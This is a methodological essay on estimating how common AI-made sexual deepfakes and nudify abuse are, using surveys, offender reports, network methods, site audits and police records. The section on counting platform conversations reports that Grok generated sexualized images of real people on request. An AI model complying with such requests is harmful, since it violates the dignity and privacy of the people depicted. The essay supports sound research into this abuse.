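The best evidence that AI was used is often outside the image, such as a payment to a nudify app. Inside the file, an examiner may find a hidden watermark, which some companies' generators add, or a record of the software used. A reliable watermark is good evidence that AI made or altered the image. But many tools add no watermark, and taking a screenshot or sending a picture through a messaging app can strip the file's record, so finding neither shows very little.

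Automatic detectors estimate the probability that an image is AI-made, but they make errors, and their error rates can be higher for compressed files or for generators that their developers did not test. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI images and wrongly flags 10 percent of others. If 26 of 100 images are AI-made, it will flag about 31, seven of them wrongly. Researchers who treated the detector's results as the truth would include its errors in their correction.

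These checks also require a copy of the image, which many victims don't have because they deleted it, saw it only on someone else's phone or received a threat about an image they never saw. Victims who still have a copy may have understood what happened better than other victims, so their answers could be more accurate.

#### Consent and privacy

Asking victims to send in sexual images could harm them again. A leak would repeat the original abuse, and uploading an image to a commercial detector gives the company that runs it a copy. In many countries, researchers who received a sexual image of a child would break the law, even if the image was fake. Some researchers would also have to report the abuse to the authorities, which a teenager who answered an anonymous survey may not expect.

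Researchers can avoid collecting images by running the check on the victim's device and recording only the result. For child victims, a hotline or police unit with legal authority to handle the material could run the check. Consent to the check should be separate from consent to the main survey, and victims should be able to refuse without losing payment or support. Victims also need to decide in advance whether to hear the result, since some may prefer not to know that a picture they had thought was fake is real.

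A safer experiment could measure part of the problem without involving victims. Volunteers could supply ordinary photographs of themselves, and researchers could change the clothes or background in some of them, using either AI or hand editing. The volunteers would then look at the edited and untouched photographs and say whether each had been changed, and how. This would show how well people can tell the difference when the face and body are their own, but not how well they can do so when frightened or after a brief glance.

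### Why men and boys report more

It is hard to tell whether two surprising results reflect real differences or errors. Most of the people in publicly visible sexual deepfakes are women, but in the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 9.4 percent of men and 6.6 percent of women said someone had digitally altered an image to make them look nude or sexual. In Australia, among those who had experienced image sharing, 37.5 percent of boys and 19.7 percent of girls said that AI was involved.

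#### Adults in ten countries

Among adults, the gap between men and women is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap (8.3 to 10.6 percent for men and 5.8 to 7.4 percent for women).

Blackmailers may really target men more often, as Umbach and colleagues suggest. Men in their survey also reported more threats and more stolen images than women did. If extortion explains why more men reported altered images, most of those additional men should also have received threats, often from strangers. The published results do not include this overlap, but researchers with the data could check it.

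Blackmail also makes men more likely to know about the images, so it could create the gap even if people make fake images of men and women equally often. If men learn of 80 percent of the images of them and women learn of 56 percent, the survey's figures fit a true prevalence of about 12 percent for both. If women learn of an even smaller share, they are targeted more often than men.

Some men may have reported pranks, such as a friend pasting their face onto a stripper's body. Men were more likely than women to say that their most significant experience of image-based abuse was funny, sexy or flattering. The researchers used neutral wording to include experiences that people did not consider harmful, so a man who reported a prank made without his permission answered correctly. But such a prank is not the same problem as a former partner using a nude to humiliate a woman.

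Men who answered yes as a joke could also have widened the gap. If true prevalence was 6.6 percent for both sexes and no women made false reports, about 3 percent of the men who were not victims must have falsely said they were. Men who jokingly said yes to every question would have raised all the men's figures by a similar amount. But men and women reported almost equal rates of nonconsensual filming (14.5 and 13.9 percent) and sharing (12.4 and 12.2 percent). This is evidence against joking, unless more women than men were victims of those acts and men's false reports hid the difference. That is possible, because earlier surveys in the United States and Australia found more female than male victims of image sharing.

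For joking to explain the gap, joking men would also have to be more common in some countries than others. In South Korea, 24.0 percent of women and 13.6 percent of men reported some form of image-based sexual abuse, while in Belgium men reported it more often than women. Umbach and colleagues suspect that reluctance to answer affected the South Korean results. Blackmail and differences in awareness seem more likely than joking to explain most of the gap in reports of altered images, but the published figures cannot separate these explanations.

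#### Australian adolescents

For the Australians, it helps to convert the AI shares into prevalence among all boys and all girls.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experienced image sharing | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| AI share of those victims | 37.5% | 19.7% |
| Prevalence of image sharing reported as involving AI | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Approximate number of respondents | 18 | 13 |
| Experienced solicitation by an adult | 7.8% | 14.6% |
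| AI share of those victims | 19.8% | 3.2% |
| Prevalence of solicitation reported as involving AI | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Approximate number of respondents | 15 | 4 |

The AI share for image sharing is almost twice as high among boys, but the prevalence of AI-enabled image sharing is nearly the same for boys and girls. Girls' AI share is lower mainly because they reported about twice as much image sharing without AI (6.0 compared with 3.1 percent). Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated abuse "disproportionately targeted boys." For image sharing, the results don't show that boys are at greater risk, because the 0.4-point gap in prevalence is well within sampling error.

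The gap in solicitation is larger, but it is based on only about 15 boys and four girls. Boys may have interpreted the question more broadly. Among victims who had told someone about the abuse, 27.1 percent of boys had told a chatbot, compared with 14.6 percent of girls, and some may have counted that as AI involvement. Boys were also more likely to have used AI to change a voice, so they may be quicker to suspect an adult of doing the same.

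A very small number of boys answering as a joke could have produced much of the difference. If eight of the 952 boys falsely said yes to everything, removing them would lower the AI share from 37.5 to about 25 percent for image sharing and from 19.8 to about 10 percent for solicitation. The checks for inattention, implausibly fast answers and duplicate respondents removed only 16 people from the entire survey, and they would not catch a boy who read every question carefully and lied for fun.

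Adolescents have given false answers on this scale before. In a US school survey in the 1990s, 253 students said they had an artificial limb, but only two said so again when interviewed at home. Some had probably ticked the wrong box, and others must have thought it was funny. Joseph Robinson-Cimpian showed in 2014 that a few such students can create false differences between groups, because those who lie about one rare trait often lie about others.

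Researchers can use that tendency to find these respondents by asking about several unrelated rare things, such as having an artificial limb or being unusually tall, and checking whether the same people claim an improbable number of them. They should then publish the results both with and without those respondents, since some teenagers really do have unusual lives. Reporting several kinds of abuse is not a good reason to exclude anyone, because victims of one kind are more likely to have suffered another.

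### Questions that hide individual answers

A list experiment is one way to ask about embarrassing experiences without learning any individual's answer. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I received a telemarketing call this year," and says only how many are true. The other group does the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.80 and 1.85, the difference of 0.05 means about 5 percent of people have had the sensitive experience.

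This privacy makes the estimate very imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the 5 percent estimate from zero. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take more than 150,000 respondents in total.

*List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* (Ahlquist, 2017) shows that careless answers can also inflate estimates, because people given the longer list can choose a higher number. If 3 percent of each group always choose the maximum, they add about 3 points to the estimate, even for something that never happens. The paper describes an experiment in which the sensitive statement was about being abducted by aliens. In the group that saw it, 2.4 percent said that all five statements were true, meaning that in the same year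 they had been abducted by aliens, served on a jury, had their taxes audited, had a flight canceled and received telemarketing calls. The simple difference between the groups was still close to zero, but a more complex statistical model gave a startlingly high rate of abduction.

Randomized response, in which a die tells some respondents what to answer, introduces wrong answers on purpose. Suppose again that people say yes on a one, no on a six and tell the truth otherwise. A victim says yes five times out of six, and a nonvictim says no five times out of six, so sensitivity and specificity are both 5/6. If 20 percent of respondents say yes, the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives

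(0.20 − 1/6) / (4/6) = 0.05

or 5 percent. Unlike in an ordinary survey, the researchers know these error rates because they chose them. But the calculation fails if people ignore the die or misunderstand the instructions.

Random answers can distort estimates from the crosswise model, a popular survey method in which respondents say whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same or different. The harmless question might be whether their mother was born between January and March. Respondents who answer at random pull the estimate toward 50 percent. If true prevalence is 1 percent and 5 percent of people answer at random, the estimate will be about 3.5 percent. *Evaluating Sensitive Question Techniques* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2016) found that one version of the model produced a considerable number of false positives.

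Researchers had often missed this because they assumed that the method yielding the higher figure was more accurate. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas) combined results for 141 items and found that crosswise estimates exceeded those from direct questions by 4.88 percentage points on average. Greater honesty could explain the gap, but so could about one in ten respondents answering at random. *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann) warns that such methods can count respondents as having a sensitive trait they don't have.

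For AI-enabled harassment, the larger limitation is that these techniques can reduce underreporting caused by shame but cannot detect victims who do not know they were targeted. A woman who does not know about a fake image of herself will honestly answer no, however well the researchers protect her privacy. Researchers also cannot ask victims how they found out or whether AI was involved, because the techniques hide which respondents are victims. The techniques are most useful for checking answers to a direct question about something victims usually know, such as a threat to share an image, in a survey with many thousands of respondents.

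### Reporting a range

When nobody knows the error rates, researchers can repeat the calculation with different plausible assumptions, which is called a sensitivity analysis. (The name is unrelated to a question's sensitivity.) Suppose that 3 percent of 2,000 adults report a fake sexual image of themselves. The researchers think that between 40 and 80 percent of victims would say yes, because many do not know about the image, and that specificity is between 98.5 and 99.8 percent.

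| | Specificity 98.5% | Specificity 99.8% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity 80% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Sensitivity 40% | 3.9% | 7.0% |

True prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 1.9 to 7.0 percent. Adding the sampling error of a simple random sample, which puts the observed rate between about 2.3 and 3.7 percent, widens this to roughly 1 to 9 percent. Researchers can also simulate thousands of combinations of sensitivity, specificity and sampling error and report the range that contains 95 percent of the results. This range is usually narrower because the most extreme values rarely occur together. It depends, however, on how likely the researchers consider each value.

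Researchers need to explain their assumptions so that readers can judge them. A lower limit for specificity might come from a question in the same survey that nobody could truthfully answer "yes" to, and a range for sensitivity from studies of how victims discovered images. The researchers should choose both before they see the results, or they may be tempted to pick values that support the figure they expected. Men and women, or adults and teenagers, may need separate ranges. Researchers also have to add the uncertainty about "don't know" answers.

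A press release could read: "Three percent of adults reported that someone had made a fake sexual image of them. After allowing for mistaken answers, victims who do not know about the images, and sampling error, the true figure could be between 1 and 9 percent." Most journalists will still lead with the 3 percent, but they will also have the range.

Researchers can also report how large the errors would have to be to erase the finding. The 3 percent estimate would disappear if 3 percent of nonvictims wrongly said yes, which is plausible in an opt-in panel with careless respondents. Error is less likely to account for all of the Australian AI share of 26 percent, because 26 percent of the victims whose cases did not involve AI would have to wrongly say that they did.

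## Checking surveys against other evidence

A victim survey cannot show how many people never learn that someone made a fake image of them. Other people sometimes know, including the person who made it, classmates who shared it and researchers who search the sites where it appears. But researchers often lack the information they need to convert a count of offenders, acquaintances, conversations or web pages into a count of victims.

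### What offenders can report

Offender surveys can record cases that victims could not report because they don't know about them. For example, a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself can report that he made it and which app he used, if he answers truthfully.

*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey by Rebecca Umbach and four colleagues. They questioned 7,231 adults from a market research company's online panels, about 2,400 each in Australia, Britain and the United States. Overall, 3.2 percent said they had made, shared or threatened to share an AI-made sexual image of someone without permission. The rate was 6.1 percent in Britain, 3.5 percent in Australia and 2.6 percent in the United States. The simple average of these three rates is 4.1 percent, so the researchers probably weighted the countries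 by population, which would make the combined figure mostly reflect the American rate.

Offenders seem to find the question about AI easier to answer than victims do. Another 1.4 percent of respondents said they had done these things with images altered without AI, and only 0.5 percent were unsure. A further 0.3 percent had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. Their victims may well report a fake image in a survey even though no such image existed.

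People have an obvious reason to hide a crime, which lowers the estimate, while joke answers raise it.

Even a perfectly accurate offender rate does not give the number of victims. In a closed population,

victims = offenders × targets per offender / offenders per victim

Suppose that 32 of 1,000 adults are offenders who target other members of the group. If each targets one person and no two choose the same person, there are 32 victims. If each targets three people, again with no overlap, there are 96. If all 32 target only the same woman, there is one victim.

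A few prolific offenders can greatly raise the average number of targets per offender. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey made fake nudes of more than 30 classmates, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a North American case with more than 60 alleged victims. The three-country survey found roughly 230 offenders. If two of them had 60 targets each and the rest had one, the average would be 1.5, so those two people would have raised the estimated number of victims by half. Another sample of the same size might easily include no such offenders, or four of them.

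The 3.2 percent also includes people who only forwarded an image someone else had made, which adds an offender without adding a victim. Some targets, such as foreign celebrities, fall outside the population a victim survey covers. The question Hedrih quotes covered only images of adults, so it leaves out a man whose only target was 16.

A better offender survey would ask how many different people the respondent had targeted, how many of them were private individuals, and how many of those knew about the images. The last answer would help fill the largest gap in victim surveys, which is victims who do not know they were targeted. If offenders described 400 private targets and believed that 240 did not know, that would suggest about 40 percent did. Offenders can be wrong, since a woman may find out and say nothing, but few other people can report on victims who do not know.

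Offender reports may also help explain why men report more fake images than women do. Among respondents who had shared sexual deepfakes, 56 percent said the images showed men and 41 percent said they showed women. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, a summary of the Australian interviews by Flynn and colleagues, describes men as targets of blackmail, humor and humiliation, and women as targets of people who wanted to harm, control or sexualize them. The high rate among men may therefore be partly real. But the 56 percent covers only shared images, and images that people make for sexual gratification and keep to themselves may more often show women. Even if the rates were equal, women could be harmed more. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) argues that a fake sexual image damages women's reputations in ways that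 have no equivalent for men, because people judge women's sexuality more harshly.

In Steel's survey, 55 percent of teenagers had used a nudify tool on pictures of themselves. This figure could be mistaken for an offender rate, but it does not measure how many teenagers made images of peers without permission. Steel reports that boys did so more often than girls.

How Steel's respondents were recruited is another reason for caution. The panel company showed a consent form and the questions to 9,098 parents, and 967 (11 percent) agreed. Of the 936 teenagers who then agreed to take part, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17, which suggests that the company had poor information about them or that someone else was answering. Steel calls the victimization rates a lower bound because the questions left out abuse by adults, but that would be true only if the sample were representative and the answers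 accurate. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 Americans of the same ages in fall 2025, several months after Steel, and found that 8 percent had used AI to create sexual content of any kind, including content showing fictional characters.

### Friends and classmates

Teenagers often know about abuse that happened to someone else. In the Common Sense Media survey, 13 percent knew someone who had made sexual content with AI, and 18 percent had made it themselves or knew someone who had. Nine percent had shared such content, and 25 percent had shared it or knew someone who had.

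The survey's closest measure of victimization was whether teenagers had seen sexual content of themselves that they believed was AI-made. Forty-four percent of the teenagers had seen sexual content of anyone that they believed was AI-made. Of these, 11 percent had seen such content showing themselves, and 24 percent had seen it showing themselves or someone they knew, which is about 5 and 11 percent of all the teenagers. The 5 percent is close to Thorn's 6 percent, although it includes images that teenagers made of themselves and excludes victims who had heard about an image but never seen it.

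The combined figure is always at least as high as the figure for oneself, and it grows with the number of friends. If *p* is prevalence, each person has *d* friends, victims are scattered at random and friends always find out, then

share reporting "me or a friend" = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*d* + 1)

The table assumes that prevalence is 2 percent in every row.

| Friends per person | "Me or a friend," if friends always find out | "Me or a friend," if friends learn of a quarter of cases |
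|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 11% | 4% |
| 10 | 20% | 7% |
| 20 | 35% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 24% |

The Australian self-or-friend figure of 3.9 percent is not a measure of prevalence. A country where teenagers count more people as friends, or talk more openly about abuse, will have a higher self-or-friend rate even if the abuse is no more common.

However, friends are not a random sample of people. In the Common Sense Media survey, about half of the teenagers who had made sexual content with AI knew someone else who had, compared with about one in nine of those who had not. If victims cluster in the same way, perhaps because one boy targets a whole group of girls, many of the friends who could report a case are victims themselves. The combined rate would then be lower than in the table.

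The network scale-up method uses friends' knowledge in a way that allows for the size of their networks. Instead of asking whether respondents know any victims, researchers ask how many they know, then divide by the number of people they know altogether:

estimated prevalence = victims known to respondents / people known to respondents

Few people can say how many people they know, so researchers estimate the number from groups of known size. Suppose a city has 100,000 teenagers, 3,000 of whom belong to swimming clubs. If respondents know six swimmers on average, they know about 6/3,000 of the city's teenagers, or 200. If they also know one victim on average, the estimated prevalence is 1/200, or 0.5 percent. Several respondents may count the same victim, but this does not distort the estimate because she is also counted several times among the people they know.

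*Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014) describes three sources of error in the basic method. Barrier effects arise when some respondents have little contact with victims, for instance because the victims are concentrated in a few schools. Transmission error means respondents know a victim without knowing that she is one. Recall error means they count wrongly. Transmission error is probably the largest of the three for sexual images. If friends learn of only a quarter of cases, the 0.5 percent in the example should be 2 percent.

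Researchers can estimate that fraction by asking victims how many of their friends know about the abuse. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale up Method* (2020) cites work on this "visibility factor". With fake images, friends sometimes learn first, as when boys pass a picture around before the girl in it hears about it. The network scale-up method can therefore pick up some victims whom a direct question would miss, but those victims can't tell researchers how many of their friends know.

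The closest large application concerns a different crime. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Scale of Harm* describes how International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking organization, combined network scale-up questions in Philippine household surveys with an analysis of other data. WeProtect's *Strengthening the Fight Against Online Child Exploitation* reports the study's estimate that traffickers abused nearly half a million children, or one in 100, to produce new sexual material for sale in 2022. Nyarko-Agyei et al. (2024) developed a version for Philippine survey data that pools information across regions to produce estimates for municipalities without surveying each one separately. Neighbors are much less likely to notice a picture on someone's phone than signs of a trafficker abusing children in a nearby house, so the method would probably work better for fakes that circulate in a school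 than for those that adults make in private.

### Counting conversations on a platform

Researchers can observe abuse on a public platform without surveying anyone. In the Grok study, Fontana and colleagues started from about 2 million public conversations and could analyze 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. A model that processes both text and images flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok complied. One researcher then checked every flagged conversation by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041.

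In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users wrote as if the picture showed themselves. Without those conversations, the rate is 2.94 percent. The rates with and without them are both shares of conversations in which Grok made an image, so neither estimates how many people were victims.

The hand check removed 1,117 false positives, but nobody checked the 47,398 conversations that the model had not flagged. Fontana and colleagues believe that the model missed few cases, because it caught about 98 percent of them in a test on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. That figure reflects one missed case among the 100 unflagged. If 1 percent of all the unflagged conversations were also missed cases, there would be about 474 more, and the rate would be 4 percent. With only one missed case in the test, however, the true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to 2,500. Checking another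 thousand unflagged conversations by hand would narrow that range considerably.

The figures also depend on what counts as intimate. Sixty percent of the confirmed conversations included a request for more revealing clothing, and 42 percent included a request to remove clothes or show more skin. A woman whom Grok had depicted in a bunny suit might answer no to a survey question about "nude or sexual" images even if she had seen the picture, so her case would count in the conversation data but not in the survey.

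In January 2026, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers and restricted edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The study covers only public conversations after these changes. A drop in the public rate might mean that users had stopped, or that they had moved to private apps.

### From images to victims

Fontana and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that users generated millions of sexualized images of real people with Grok in the weeks after its image-editing tool launched in December 2025. The number of private individuals who could report this abuse in a survey is much smaller than the number of images. The calculation below starts from a round figure of 3 million images and uses the later Grok study where possible, but the other steps are assumptions for illustration.

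| Step | Basis | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Images | Round figure | 3,000,000 |
| Incidents | Assumes three images per conversation | 1,000,000 |
| People shown, counting repeats | 1.19 per conversation in the Grok study | 1,190,000 |
| Private individuals, counting repeats | 22.7% in the Grok study | 270,000 |
| Different private individuals | Assumes that each appears in three conversations | 90,000 |
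| Those who know | Assumes 40% | 36,000 |

Removing repeats is the least certain step. In the Grok study, 839 users accounted for the 1,526 cases, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Ten incidents from one user could involve one victim or ten. If every private individual appeared only once, there would be 270,000 victims instead of 90,000. The 22.7 percent is also uncertain, because the model that sorted targets into private individuals, celebrities and other roles was right only 52 percent of the time in a test.

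If all these people belonged to a population of 500 million, even 270,000 would be only 0.05 percent of it, or about one person in a survey of 2,000. Surveys of fake sexual images have found rates of 1 percent and more. Grok's public posts can therefore explain only a small part of what respondents report. The rest must come from private apps, other platforms, earlier years and wrong answers. This comparison cannot show how much each of those sources contributes, but it shows that Grok's image count cannot be used to confirm a survey estimate.

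### Searching sites for named people

Public figures are easier to count because the people who post fakes of them usually attach their names. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington think tank that studies disinformation, built a search engine to look for every member of the US Congress on 11 well-known deepfake sites. The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024) explains that the project searched for full names, abbreviations and nicknames. The search found 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women.

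An audit like this can find victims whom a survey would miss. Nina Jankowicz, who runs the organization, learned of deepfakes of herself in 2023 only because she had set up a Google Alert. The researchers contacted the offices of all 26 members, some of whom might otherwise have truthfully answered in a survey that they knew of no deepfakes of themselves.

The results also show that mentions can far outnumber victims, averaging 1,355 per member. American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* calls them "instances of such content," but one video can produce many mentions if people repost it. A mention can also come from a request for a fake that nobody has made, or refer to someone else with the same name. Researchers therefore need to open at least a sample of the results to confirm that they show the right person.

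Nearly one in six women in Congress appeared on the sites, about 60 times the rate for men (one in 386). The organization's figure of 70 times probably compares odds instead of probabilities. Only one of the 26 was a man, so neither ratio is precise, and finding a second man would have halved both. Women were far more likely to appear, whatever the exact ratio.

An audit's results also depend on when it is done. After the researchers notified the members, the content showing 14 of them disappeared in less than 48 hours, and most or all of the content showing another nine followed, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The same search a week later would have found much less, although the 26 members would still have been victims.

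In a follow-up, Shultz searched about two dozen sites for roughly 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. The preliminary results again show a large gap between women and men. Legislators in countries with explicit laws against sexual deepfakes were less likely to appear on the sites, which Shultz takes as a sign that such laws deter people. They may, but the difference could also reflect how well known a country's politicians are abroad and whether the chosen sites serve speakers of its language.

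An audit gives a minimum count for the sites it covers, if the matches are correct. It misses images in closed groups and on private phones. It also works poorly for ordinary people, because someone who posts a fake of a neighbor may not give her name, and if he does, thousands of other people may have the same name.

### Police, hotline and helpline records

Police records cover fewer cases than surveys, but investigators can establish facts that victims cannot. If they examine an offender's phone, they may find the app used to make the images, the original photographs, and pictures of people who did not know they had been targeted. Researchers could use such cases to estimate what share of targets know about the images. The estimate would probably be too high, because police usually seize a phone after at least one victim has complained.

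Most published police figures do not show how many offenses involved AI. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, asked all 43 police forces in England and Wales about intimate image offenses, and 25 gave enough information for its main analysis. Jones's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* gives a total of 5,151 offenses in the year to June 2025, up 27 percent from 4,058 three years earlier. This total combines real images with fakes, so the share involving AI is unknown. It also leaves out London's Metropolitan Police, which did not supply data.

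Changes in the law and in recording rules make the trend hard to interpret. Threats to share intimate images became an offense in 2021, but police forces did not have to record them separately until January 31, 2024. Among the 11 forces that could provide figures, recorded threats rose by 344 percent between the year to June 2022 and the year to June 2025. Jones attributes part of that increase to better recording. The Online Safety Act of 2023 explicitly brought digitally altered images into the law, and creating them became an offense in 2026. If a woman's former partner makes a fake of her and never shares it, the act can appear in the 2026 statistics, but it might not have counted in 2022.

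Newly created offenses can also change national police totals. Sexual offenses recorded by police in England and Wales rose 11 percent to 209,079 in the year to March 2025. End Violence Against Women Coalition (2025) reports that about 13,000 of these were recorded under two new offenses, sharing or threatening to share intimate images and sending pictures of genitals. Without them, the increase would have been about 4 percent. The crime survey found no significant change in the prevalence of sexual assault over the same period.

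The records also depend on which victims decide to report. In the cases that Refuge analyzed, 76 percent of the victims whose sex was known were female, whereas in the ten-country survey men reported more fake images than women did. Women may suffer more of the abuse that leads people to call the police, such as threats from a former partner, while men may not report a prank or may be too embarrassed to report blackmail. Some records count the people police took action against instead of victims. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Characteristics of image-based sexual abuse recorded by police* covers 771 such people in four jurisdictions in 2022–23, any of whom could have had several victims.

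Hotlines that receive reports of child sexual abuse material count reports or files rather than victims. Medeiros and colleagues cite more than 30,000 reports in 2025 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse, about users who had tried to generate such material from uploaded images or text. These were attempts, and a text prompt need not describe a real child. The *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) from the Internet Watch Foundation, the main British hotline, lists revictimization among the harms. An offender who makes new images of a child from old abuse material can produce a thousand files that all show the same victim.

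Medeiros and colleagues also report that students had used nudify tools on classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. UNICEF's surveys imply more than a million victims in nine countries in a single year. Even if nine in ten of the children who said they were victims were mistaken, the survey estimate would still be more than 150 times the number of identified victims. Known cases are a small fraction of the total, but this comparison does not show which survey estimate is right.

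Helplines have a similar problem with repeated contacts, since one teenager may call five times. But they hear from many more victims than a survey of 2,000 people does, so they can provide information that the survey cannot. If staff recorded how each caller found out about an image and what evidence there was that AI was used to make it, researchers could use the answers to improve their survey questions, though not to estimate prevalence.

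### Why comparing lists does not find the hidden victims

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many people are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. For two lists of victims,

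estimated total = people on list A × people on list B / people on both lists

Suppose 1,000 people in a region have been the subject of an AI-made sexual image and 400 of them know about it. Of those 400, 80 have gone to the police and 100 have called a helpline. If calling the helpline doesn't affect whether someone goes to the police, about 20 people will be on both lists, and the estimate is 80 × 100 / 20 = 400.

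That number is right for victims who know they were harassed, but it leaves out the 600 who don't. They cannot appear on either list, so the overlap between the lists contains no information about them.

The assumption that the lists are independent is also unrealistic. Helpline staff may advise callers to go to the police. If 50 people are then on both lists, the estimate drops to 160, fewer than half of the victims who know. Victims may instead choose one or the other, because those who distrust the police are more likely to call a helpline. If only five people are on both lists, the estimate rises to 1,600. Researchers would not know which error they had made unless they asked victims how they had come to each service.

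Pairing an audit with a survey looks more promising, because an audit can include people who do not know about the images. Suppose an audit finds 20 members of a parliament on deepfake sites. In a confidential survey that records names, ten members report such images, and eight of them are among the 20. The estimated total is 20 × 10 / 8 = 25. But a widely shared video is easier for both the researchers and the member to find, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce and 25 is probably too low. If the researchers notify the 20 members before the survey, the overlap will be even less informative, because all 20 will already know about the images.

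With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the links between them, such as referrals from a helpline to the police. They also need enough personal information to match people across the lists, which anonymous surveys avoid collecting.

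## Telling real growth from changed reporting

A survey that misses many victims can still show a trend if it misses the same share every time. If researchers record half of all victims in each of two years and the number of victims doubles, their estimate doubles too. But a change in the share they record looks the same in the results as a change in the number of victims.

Researchers control six features of a survey that can produce a false trend.

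| Feature | Change that could look like growth |
|---|---|
| Population | The second survey leaves out people over 60, who report less abuse |
| Sample source | An opt-in panel with many heavy internet users replaces a random sample |
| Mode | Children answer on a tablet instead of to an interviewer, which roughly doubled reports of sexual violence in the Malawi experiment |
| Wording | A question about deepfake videos becomes one about any AI-made image |
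| Answer options | "Don't know" disappears, and some unsure people choose yes |
| Reference period | "In the past 12 months" becomes "ever" |

Changing the earlier questions in a survey can affect how people answer a later one, even if its wording stays the same. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has asked adults about anti-social behavior in the same words since 2012. In April 2025, the ONS removed questions on home and vehicle security that some respondents used to answer just before those on anti-social behavior. The share of adults who said they had experienced or witnessed anti-social behavior rose from 35.5 percent in the year to March 2025 to 40.9 percent the following year.

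The ONS randomly assigns people to four versions of the questionnaire, and only two of them had contained those questions. The share rose by 6 to 7 percentage points in those two versions and by 4 to 5 points in the other two. Excluding the two affected versions lowered the overall increase from 5.4 points to 4.4, so the ONS concluded that most of the increase was genuine.

### When awareness grows

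Respondents can change even if the questionnaire does not. Suppose that 2 percent of people are victims of AI-enabled harassment in both years, but the share of victims who recognize AI rises from 40 to 80 percent:

first year: 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008

second year: 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016

The reported rate doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 percent without a single additional victim. If nobody reports abuse falsely, then

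reported growth = true growth × growth in the share of victims recorded

where each term is the later figure divided by the earlier one. If reports triple while recognition doubles, the abuse itself has grown by half.

Only 28.1 percent of adults in the ten-country survey knew even a little about deepfake pornography in 2023, so awareness has had plenty of room to grow since then. Greater awareness can also lead more people to wrongly report hand-edited pictures as AI-made.

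The same problem can hide real growth. If true prevalence doubles from 2 to 4 percent, but AI-made images become harder to recognize and so the share of victims who notice AI falls from 80 to 40 percent, the reported rate stays at 1.6 percent.

Researchers can check whether reports of fake images of any kind are rising, because victims can report these without identifying the tool. If the total stays level while the share attributed to AI rises, victims may have become more aware of AI, or perpetrators may have switched to it from ordinary editing software. If the total rises, real growth is more likely, although victims may also be finding out about the images more often.

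### Women journalists in 2020 and 2025

Posetti and colleagues compared their 2025 survey with one from 2020. The share of women journalists and media workers who reported offline abuse, harassment or attacks connected with online violence rose from 20 percent of 596 respondents to 42 percent of 353.

The researchers used a z-test, which checks whether a gap between two random samples could plausibly be due to chance. With random samples, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the 22-point gap. But neither sample was random. Both surveys spread through professional networks, and the test cannot show whether those networks reached the same kinds of women in both years.

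If the 2020 sample was accurate and the true rate stayed at 20 percent, women journalists who had suffered offline harm must have been almost three times as likely as others to enter the 2025 sample. A difference that large is possible if more of the organizations sharing the survey in 2025 worked with women under attack. The 2025 survey also recruited activists, so more of its women journalists may be activists too. This probably explains little of the increase, because activists reported only slightly more offline harm (44 percent).

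Some evidence points to a real change. The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence at work barely changed, from 73 to 75 percent. If the second sample contained more victims of abuse, that share would probably have risen more. The new "prefer not to say" option does not explain the increase either, because excluding the 6.5 percent of respondents who chose it would raise the 2025 figure to about 44 percent.

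However, the question covers any time in the past, so a woman who took part in both surveys could truthfully change her answer from no to yes but not from yes to no. Respondents also have to judge for themselves whether offline harm was connected to online abuse, and they may have become quicker to see a connection after five years of publicity about online threats turning into attacks. Offline harm may well have increased, but the two surveys do not establish that it doubled, and they provide no evidence about whether AI contributed to any increase.

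### Young Australians in 2021 and 2026

Cubitt and colleagues asked the same screening questions as the 2021 Australian Child Maltreatment Study, but the share of young people reporting online sexual victimization before age 18 was much lower in 2026.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Either form of abuse | 21.3% | 14.9% |
| Image sharing, girls | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| Image sharing, boys | 3.8% | 5.0% |
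| Solicitation by an adult, girls | 26.3% | 14.6% |
| Solicitation by an adult, boys | 7.6% | 7.8% |

The surveys also differed in age range, recruitment method and format. In 2021, interviewers telephoned people aged 16 to 24 on randomly generated mobile numbers. In 2026, researchers used quotas to recruit people aged 16 to 18 from a panel and gave them an online questionnaire.

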